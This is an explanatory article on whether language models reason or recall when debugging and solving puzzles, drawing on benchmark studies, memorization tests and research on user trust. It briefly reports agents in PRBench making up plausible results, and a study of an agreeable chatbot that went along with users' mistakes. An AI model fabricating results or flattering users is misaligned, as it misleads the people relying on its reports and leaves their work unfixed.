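Running the program exposes this kind of mistake by showing that the condition behaves normally. Encouraging the models to use the tools removed 63% of Luna 6's errors on the rewrites and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. Both models already made few errors, so their accuracy rose by only 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, and Sol 6.1's did not improve. The models also used 14.7 to 27.0 times as many tokens, took 5.3 to 7.7 times as long and cost 3.4 to 5.0 times as much. For Luna 6, the cost of 1,000 attempts rose from $0.32 to $1.60.

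When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of attempts on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 mostly ran short scripts instead, and Luna 6 usually just read the code. They still got most of the benefit. Earlier agents had often struggled to operate a debugger, but Sol 6.1 did better by only reading the code than either of the other models did with a debugger.

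### Why the two results differ so much

Haroon and colleagues counted only faults that a model had already found in the original program, but that doesn't explain the gap. Luna 6 missed 3.3% of the faults in the rewritten programs. Even if it had found all of those missed faults in the originals, it would have lost only about 3.4% of its earlier successes, compared with 78% for the older models.

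Three other differences could matter. The models in the October study are newer, the programs in the 2025 study averaged 250 lines, and some of that study's rewrites used misleading names and comments. Neither team ran its models on the other's programs, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The results with distractors suggest that extra length alone does little harm up to about 65 lines, but they don't show what happens at 250.

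The rise in CruxEval scores from 46–81% to 93–98% supports the view that the models themselves improved. But CruxEval is public, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that models may have seen its answers in training.

### Comparing the code with a remembered solution

The October study has a similar weakness. Its LeetCode problems all date from before July 2024 and come from the part of a dataset meant for training code models. The rewrites changed the programs but not the problem descriptions, so a model could recognise the problem, recall a correct solution and look for where the given program differs.

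In the example, the model could compare the code with a memorized `range(len(values) - n, len(values))` and identify the line with the extra `- 1` without tracing the list. Programmers who know a standard algorithm well often debug this way too. But the method doesn't work for code whose correct version the model has never seen.

This explanation works best for the renamed programs, where each line still matches a line of the original. It is less complete for the restructured ones, because the model has to work out at least some of what the code does to match the `while` condition to the end of a `range`. Its answer would then depend partly on memory and partly on an intermediate result, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

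### What models remember of SWE-bench

Memorization is an even greater concern with SWE-bench, a widely used test in which an agent must resolve real issues from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the test, contains 500 hand-selected tasks. The issues and their fixes are on the web, so they can easily end up in training text.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what models remembered without showing them any code. They gave each model a task's identifier and parts of the issue, then looked for details that hadn't been in the prompt. For every model, they found clear evidence of leaked data in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model could reproduce parts of the fix or its tests. The larger figure may include some lucky guesses, since a model that knows a project well could infer which file an issue concerns, but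 reproducing the fix is much harder to explain that way.

They then rewrote the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. For example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. Here is how the share of resolved issues changed:

| Model | Original projects | Rewritten projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
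| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model had the largest drop, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked data. For the other three models, renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little difference. The agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to find their way around the project. In one case, without the familiar names, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, but it ended up with the same fix.

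New names could make a project harder for anyone to understand, so Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the rewrite, which suggests that the earlier drop came from lost familiarity. But the sample is small. A loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five issues, and a difference that small could easily disappear by chance.

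*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks from SWE-bench Verified if a model had probably seen the project in training and the fix was already in the project's code when the training data ended. This lowered the 2023 models' overall scores by 42.5% of their original value, and the 2025 models' scores by only 5.2%. But on issues that would take a person one to four hours, each of the ten best entries lost more than 20%.

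Newer models therefore seem to depend less on remembered fixes, at least for easier bugs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons. For instance, a fix that developers later replaced may have involved an unusually difficult part of the project.

A model can also score well on SWE-bench by copying solutions from the prompt, which requires neither memory nor much reasoning. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 fixes by an agent based on GPT-4 and found that the issue text contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.

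OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is rapid progress on longer, more realistic tasks, but they also come from public code. A similar rise on SWE-bench Pro's private projects would be much better evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar code.

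### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Sol 6.1 located 99.9% of the faults in rewritten programs without running them or using an outside tool that applies formal rules about what code means. Dependence on a program's exact wording can't explain that result. For short programs, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's prediction now looks wrong. They argue that larger models and more code won't make reasoning about programs reliable, because the models lack those formal rules.

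The October results don't extend to a large project where nobody has described the intended behaviour. Each program in that study was short, had a precise description and was known to contain exactly one bug. *SWE-sweep* (2026) removes most of this help by having agents look for bugs across whole projects without a bug report. The projects that Chen and colleagues rewrote were also large, and the names in the code still affected how well models from 2026 performed.

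Even for short programs, a model could still be comparing the code with a remembered solution, because none of these rewrites changed what the correct program should do. Changing the task as well would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the function should return the average of the n numbers before the latest one, and its loop uses `range(len(values) - n - 1, len(values) - 1)`. For [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2, it adds 4 and 6 and correctly returns 5.0. A model that works from the description would find nothing wrong, while one that compares the code with the familiar average of the last n numbers would report that the loop stops one element early.

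## Using a concept where no answer has been published

A model can recite from memory that `range` excludes its end, but it has to apply that rule to work out where an unfamiliar loop stops. Researchers can separate the two abilities by asking a model both to state a concept and to use it, or by giving it a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

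GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and when questioned further, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

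Their argument starts from exams. A short exam works for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and will also write faulty haikus, all with the same fault. To make this precise, let f be an interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that people actually hold,

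f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

A person who answers all of S correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model might misunderstand it in a way that no person does, and could then answer all of S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and took a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined:

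| Task | Example from the study | A similar task for `range` | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | Decide whether `range(2, 3)` includes position 3 | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game with a strictly dominant strategy | Write a loop over the last two elements | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a partly hidden haiku | Correct the loop's second bound | 40% |

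The paper reports a classification rate of 0.55, which is the share of wrong answers doubled so that guessing would score 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Claude did best at generating examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example and then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that models have conflicting versions of the same concept. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely gave conflicting answers but still got 52% of the edits wrong.

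The study's weakest point is its assumption that nobody who understood the concepts would make these mistakes. The researchers support it with examples, but they had no human control group. Programmers who know that `range` excludes its end still write off-by-one errors, so for this concept a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. A wrong answer may come from a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

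A stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a definition, only modestly raised the share of concepts on which a model then passed ten more questions. But passing all ten is demanding, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

The seven models are also old, and models from late 2026 can apply the rule about `range` well enough to locate nearly every planted fault in short programs. But earlier that year, models could still state an idea without being able to use it on longer and less familiar tasks. *PRBench* (2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of physics papers and found that they often understood a paper's method and wrote structurally complete code, but got the wrong numbers. Some agents made up plausible results.

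ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both have successors now, scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect it needed, but went on to compare the game with Tetris and Frogger and never acted on that idea. A debugging assistant would fail in much the same way if it mentioned the right cause among several others, then edited the wrong line.

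### The right colour from the wrong rule

A correct answer can also come from a wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports many such cases in ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

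In one puzzle, digits stand for colours, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead stated that the rule was to take the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. For the row 1, 4, 7, each digit occurs once, so both rules give 4. If the middle digit changes to 9, the intended answer is 9, but Claude's rule gives 7.

Beger and colleagues gave 480 such puzzles to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to state their rule along with the answer, and the researchers judged each rule by hand. When o3 was given the grids as text and could use Python, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people had solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's.

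The comparison with people is a little unfair. People saw pictures, so they had no digits to sort, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from what it did, although the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Still, the difference between 27% and 7% is large, and Claude's rule depends on digits that have no meaning in the puzzle.

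With pictures instead of text, the models had the opposite problem. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. A small, unfinished experiment, *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), found both problems when models had to discover altered laws of physics in simulated universes. With an altered law of drag, all five runs predicted the motion well, but only one recovered the right exponent. With an altered law of gravity, four of five runs recovered the exponent, but only one passed the long-range prediction test.

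Testing the same rule on more inputs can expose a shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open models. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but even the best model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If every grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, all ten would be right only about 1% of the time. So the successes cluster, with the model solving some puzzles completely and others only in part. Partial success could come from a shortcut that happens to work on several grids or from mistakes in applying the right rule.

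Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' activations. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. The models had therefore learned something more general than individual puzzles, though this often wasn't enough to solve a puzzle reliably.

### Eight disks

Tracing a long loop means applying one rule many times without a mistake. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested this kind of work with four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

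Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. At around eight disks, the reasoning models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. In River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

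In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

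Apple's researchers accepted part of this and, in a revised version, dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and they report that the models' first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move so early in it.

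Lawsen's program test is also less decisive than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook example, so a model may have memorized it. Writing the program is a different ability from carrying out its moves, just as defining `range` is different from tracing a loop.

Even a small chance of error per move can make a long solution likely to fail. If a model gets each move wrong with probability ε, independently, it completes m moves with probability (1 − ε)^m. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that an error rate of 0.1% per move leaves only about a 36% chance of solving a ten-disk tower. But a constant rate doesn't fit Apple's results. A first mistake after about 40 moves suggests a rate of around 2.5%, which would give only a 46% chance of success with five disks, where Claude was almost always right. The models must have made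 more mistakes per move on the larger towers.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results support both sides. When they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, to remove the problem of long answers, the model still failed with about eight or more disks. But it reliably solved a version of River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

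That is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. The hardest solvable cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is evidently a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that such puzzles test the ability to follow an algorithm like a computer more than the reasoning mathematics requires. That may be a good reason not to draw conclusions about mathematics from them. The objection is weaker for debugging, where a programmer often has to follow an algorithm step by step.

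Bubeck, who blames Apple's results on a training quirk, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.5 and later models don't have the problem. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Apple puzzles on those models.

Related experiments suggest he is at least partly right. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on long chains of equivalences. Even on problems of size 144, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode were wrong only about 1% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested without a long chain of thought, was wrong about 22% of the time. In tests of the older DeepSeek-R1, errors stayed below 1% but still built up as the chain got longer.

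*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing MD5, a standard function that turns data into a short code, in 196 steps that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would have spoiled the result. The model worked through tool calls, and the system repeated the basic arithmetic to catch mistakes. An assistant that debugs with tools has similar help, so in practice the eight-disk limit is probably a poor guide to what it can do now.

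### Two flaws in PHP

All these puzzles have known solutions, so the best evidence against recall comes from problems that nobody had solved before. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical security flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", and *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks it among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

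No report of these flaws existed, so the models could not have recalled a diagnosis. PHP's source code is public, but a model that only predicted what people usually write about it would have been unlikely to single out these lines.

The models could still have recognised a familiar type of flaw in a new place. An earlier discovery shows how this can happen. In May 2026, the security firm Calif described a PHP flaw that had gone unnoticed for 21 years (Ryan A., 2026, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*). The flaw was in `unserialize()`, a function that had produced so many others that an expert would know to look there. Calif pairs AI models with human specialists, so people deserve part of the credit for such a find.

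A success like this also doesn't show how often the models were wrong. Auditors can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so a model can raise hundreds of false alarms and still make a major discovery. Someone who asks for a single diagnosis of `average_of_last` can't rely on such testing to filter out wrong answers.

### A conjecture from 1946

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, there are 180 such pairs, slightly fewer than two per point. In the best known arrangements, the number of pairs per point grew with n, but very slowly. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Under his conjecture, for any ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

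An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. For some fixed ε, there are sets of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that have more than n^(1 + ε) pairs. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

Nobody had published a disproof in 80 years, so the model can't have recalled one. The most familiar way to continue a text about the conjecture would have been to say that it was still open.

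It is harder to say how the model found the disproof, because OpenAI's published summary of the chain of thought isn't a record of the search. Quanta Magazine describes the solution as coming "in one shot". If that is right, and no proof checker was involved, filtering out many failed attempts at this problem can't explain the success. But we can't work out the model's success rate without knowing how many other open problems it tried and failed to solve.

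Other mathematical results come from systems that do use a checker, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on Lean to reject any proof with an invalid step. Such a system can succeed even if its model is usually wrong, as long as the model is occasionally right. The results are just as true, but the model alone deserves less of the credit.

Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. The rediscoveries could involve recall, but an improvement on the best published solution can't be a copy of it. Finding an improvement may still take a lot of trial and error, and the final score doesn't show how much.

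### Right for the right reason

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the shortcut study, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab has published results similar to Apple's, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. They don't deny that the models are useful, but they worry that a rule that worked by luck may fail on the next problem.

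Bubeck replies that OpenAI builds models to solve problems that matter, and that it is more productive to discuss what they can do than to explain it away. Mitchell grants that solving problems can be enough. Her example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures through statistical associations nobody fully understands. If people can verify a result, they can use it without knowing how the system reached it.

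Bubeck's answer seems sufficient for a finished proof, because once mathematicians have checked every step, it doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by reasoning, luck or a long search. Most debugging has no check that complete. Tests cover only some inputs, and users often want a diagnosis because they can't easily judge one themselves.

Suppose a model has learned that `- 1` at the end of a `range` is always a mistake. It would repair `average_of_last` correctly, and any reasonable test would pass. Then it sees this loop, from a function that checks whether a list is in ascending order:

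```python
for i in range(len(values) - 1):
    if values[i] > values[i + 1]:
        return False
```

Here the `- 1` is necessary because the loop compares each element with the next, and the last element has nothing after it. If the model removes the `- 1`, the program runs past the end of any list that is in order and stops with an error. The program can still correctly return `False` for a list that is out of order, so a test with only such lists would pass.

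## What the reader adds to the impression

A user who can't easily judge a diagnosis still forms an impression of how the model reached it, and may attribute some of their own reasoning to the model.

### Clues, filters and memory

Suppose the user of `average_of_last` had written, "I get 3.0, as if it only counted the 6." That remark contains most of the diagnosis. If the model replies that the loop misses the last element, it adds the rule about `range`, but the user may credit it with the whole discovery.

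Users also filter the model's suggestions. A model might list five possible causes of a bug, with the real one, a faulty loop, in fourth place. The user tries them in turn, drops the ones that change nothing, and concludes that the model found the bug. If the first suggestion is right 40% of the time and the list contains the right one 90% of the time, the model can seem 90% accurate because the user ruled out the wrong suggestions.

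Memory can add to this impression. Suppose a model is right in 60 of 100 cases, and the user remembers nine in ten of the successes but only half of the failures. The user then remembers 54 successes and 20 failures, so the model seems to be right about 73% of the time.

Finally, the user may solve the problem while describing it. Programmers call this **rubber duck debugging**. They explain their code line by line to a rubber duck, and often find the fault partway through, because explaining what a line should do makes them compare it with what the line does. Writing a bug report requires a similar explanation, so someone who has just typed "the loop goes from position 2 up to position 3" is ready to see the answer in even a vague reply.

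These effects are plausible, but the case for them here rests on everyday experience and invented numbers. Records of real conversations show only how often users visibly question a chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In many of the other exchanges, the user may have checked the answer without saying so, for example by running the code.

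### ELIZA

People have read understanding into much simpler programs. One was ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in the paper *ELIZA* that the program looks for keywords in a sentence, uses rules attached to them to take the sentence apart, and then uses other rules to assemble a reply.

A rule of this kind could turn "I think" followed by any words into "Why do you think" followed by the same words. If a user typed "I think the division drops the fraction", the program would reply "Why do you think the division drops the fraction?" A programmer who tried to answer might test the division, find nothing wrong and turn to the loop. The program would have worked as a rubber duck, with no information about division, loops or Python.

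ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and some users demanded privacy to confide in it (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). Weizenbaum wanted his explanation of the program to make readers reconsider what it could do. The tendency to see human traits in such programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA shows that a very simple program can seem to understand. It doesn't follow that every program that seems to understand is equally simple. ELIZA could have prompted someone to find the bug in `average_of_last`, but it couldn't have found the bug itself.

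### An agreeable chatbot and a corrective one

*Invisible Saboteurs* tested what users notice when a chatbot goes along with their mistakes. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to improve two programs that trained a prediction model, using an agreeable chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other.

The researchers planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data or leaving in extreme values. Participants first wrote their own theories about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers encouraged them to start from those theories.

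The researchers measured performance with the F1 score of the trained model on new data:

share of possible gain = (F1 achieved − F1 at the start) / (F1 with all errors fixed − F1 at the start)

| Measure | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of possible gain | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of working time spent relying on unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |

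The gain with the agreeable chatbot was too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between participants, but each person used both chatbots, so a difference in ability between two groups can't explain the gap.

Participants rated 12 statements about each program before and after the session, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot made people more confident in true statements and less confident in false ones. But the number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. The agreeable chatbot did less harm to people who used chatbots often.

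Participants brought mistaken theories to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, but the advice they received differed. One participant asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken theory, received irrelevant code, and spent several messages trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the participant said afterwards. Another participant refused to believe a correct diagnosis from the corrective chatbot, then rated the chatbot unreliable.

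On average, participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But the corrective chatbot scored higher on three of the eight ratings: offering alternative ideas, improving the program and keeping the participant engaged.

The paper also reports that 71% of participants noticed no difference between the chatbots, which slightly overstates the result. Seventeen of the 24 didn't mention anything related to agreeableness, but five of those 17 noticed another difference, such as the tone or formatting, so only half noticed no difference. Some participants blamed themselves for the agreeable chatbot's poor advice. One thought the session had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

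The corrective chatbot also had help that its users couldn't see. A separate model, which had been given the planted errors and their solutions, worked out the user's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be agreeable and gave the other no extra instructions. So if a skilful correction impressed a participant, it was partly because the system had been given the answers. An ordinary assistant would have to find the errors itself, and the researchers acknowledge that their setup may have exaggerated the effect of sycophancy. The experiment is better evidence about users than about how well a model can debug.

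### Thinking on display

Many assistants display text about their "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users by having 234 people ask a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. Before the advice, some saw a short statement for five seconds that either promised expert guidance or expressed empathy. The rest saw no statement. The researchers used the same prompt to generate all the advice.

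The statement about expertise raised ratings of "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100 but had no significant effect on how competent the chatbot seemed. The display always lasted five seconds, and the statement described the chatbot's intentions without working on the problem, yet one participant believed that the chatbot had spent the time working towards a "logical answer". The experiment shows that a display of thinking can increase trust, but it involved neither code nor a real chain of thought.

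Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did use real chains of thought. They showed people difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each person judged eight answers, and there were 25 people in each group:

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
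|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and its chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the chain of thought accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

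In 83.0% of cases, people said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote that argument afterwards, so it played no part in producing the answer.

Readers are also poor at seeing how one step in a chain of thought affects another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people chains of thought for simple mathematics problems. For a given sentence, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

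In a problem about a man running 60-metre sprints, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that had already given the distance. The model could presumably still read the distance in the question. Readers might do better with a trace of a long loop, where a running total appears only in the model's own text, but appearances can mislead there too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar-looking self-checks, one of which had no effect while the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

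Readers can also miss errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a scene, usually with a flaw planted in the reasoning. About 60% failed to notice when the reasoning left out an important step, and a confident tone made people less likely to detect errors. People's trust closely followed their agreement with the verdict. If the same is true of debugging, a user who already suspects the loop may not notice that the explanation doesn't establish where the loop stops.

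In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026, no experiment), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue more broadly that phrases such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" make a model look like a thinker. They argue that people defer to the model when it also seems to have superior knowledge, and don't claim that looking like a thinker is enough, since nobody defers to every human being. Success on a narrow task can then pass for general competence, they warn, as when someone sees a model repair `average_of_last` and trusts it with a large project.

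Cox and colleagues' results partly fit this argument. The statement about expertise increased trust, while the one expressing empathy made the chatbot seem warmer without significantly increasing trust. The statement about expertise should also have made the chatbot seem more competent, but that effect wasn't significant.

Asking a model to give reasons for its answers can be useful in debugging, although Lack and colleagues want to discourage the practice. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time with the chain of thought and 53.8% without it. An explanation of a bug also gives the user something to test, even if it doesn't describe how the model found the bug.

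### Wishful mnemonics

The words researchers use can create a similar impression. Quanta Magazine quotes a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that assume what a program has yet to demonstrate. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, is "merely begging the question". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

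Melanie Mitchell has used the same passage to caution against such names in modern AI, and the magazine's writer applies it to "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens".

The name `average_of_last` describes what the function should do, and a programmer who trusts it may never check whether the function does it. Renaming it `f` removes that assurance. Similarly, a user could replace "the model reconsidered" with "the model produced a second answer" and see what evidence of reconsidering remains. McDermott's warning doesn't show that the original name is wrong, though. `average_of_last` is accurate once the function is correctly repaired, and "reasoning" could be accurate for a model that passes suitable tests.

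### What generous readers can't explain

A reader's generosity has no effect on a hidden test, which the model can't see while it writes a repair. Software runs the repaired program and compares its output with the expected result, so a fluent explanation doesn't help a faulty patch pass. If the experimenter counts every attempt, nobody can forget the failures. The same is true of the October 2026 experiment by Daxerer and colleagues, in which models had to name the faulty line.

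If a model's patch passes hidden tests, the reader's interpretation can't be what made it work. But passing doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the patch. The model may have recalled a known fix, or a person may have already included the solution in the bug report, as happens in SWE-bench.

### Checking a reply

Users can avoid some of these problems by withholding their own theory at first. For `average_of_last`, that means giving the model the code, the call, the expected 7.0 and the actual 3.0, without mentioning integer division. The tests of the two chatbots in *Invisible Saboteurs* support this. When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge preferred the corrective chatbot's answer for accuracy 68% of the time and the agreeable chatbot's 23%. When the question was open, the two did not differ significantly. But a correct theory can help the model, so it makes sense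 to mention the theory after the first diagnosis.

The user can also ask for a prediction before running the code. The best input is one that would give a different result under each competing theory. With the list [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 1, the function should return 8.0. If the loop stops one element early, `range(3, 3)` is empty, so the total is 0 and the function returns 0.0. If integer division were the only problem, the result would be 8. The model has to make its prediction without using tools, because it could easily explain either result afterwards.

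The user can also test the model by changing the program so that the diagnosis should change, for example by correcting the loop's second bound and submitting the same complaint in a new conversation. The model should now point out that the code returns 7.0, not 3.0. If it still reports that the loop stops early, it is probably responding to the complaint or to a familiar kind of bug. Replies vary by chance, so repeating the test makes the result more reliable.

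If the user can't run the code, asking for the strongest arguments for and against the diagnosis may help, though the evidence comes from the small study by Palod and colleagues.

A repair needs its own test, preferably one that the model hasn't seen. The repaired function should return 5.0 for n = 4, so testing that value would expose a false repair that always returns 7.0. Users who want to know how far to trust an assistant can write down its first diagnosis each time, before trying anything, and count how often it is right.
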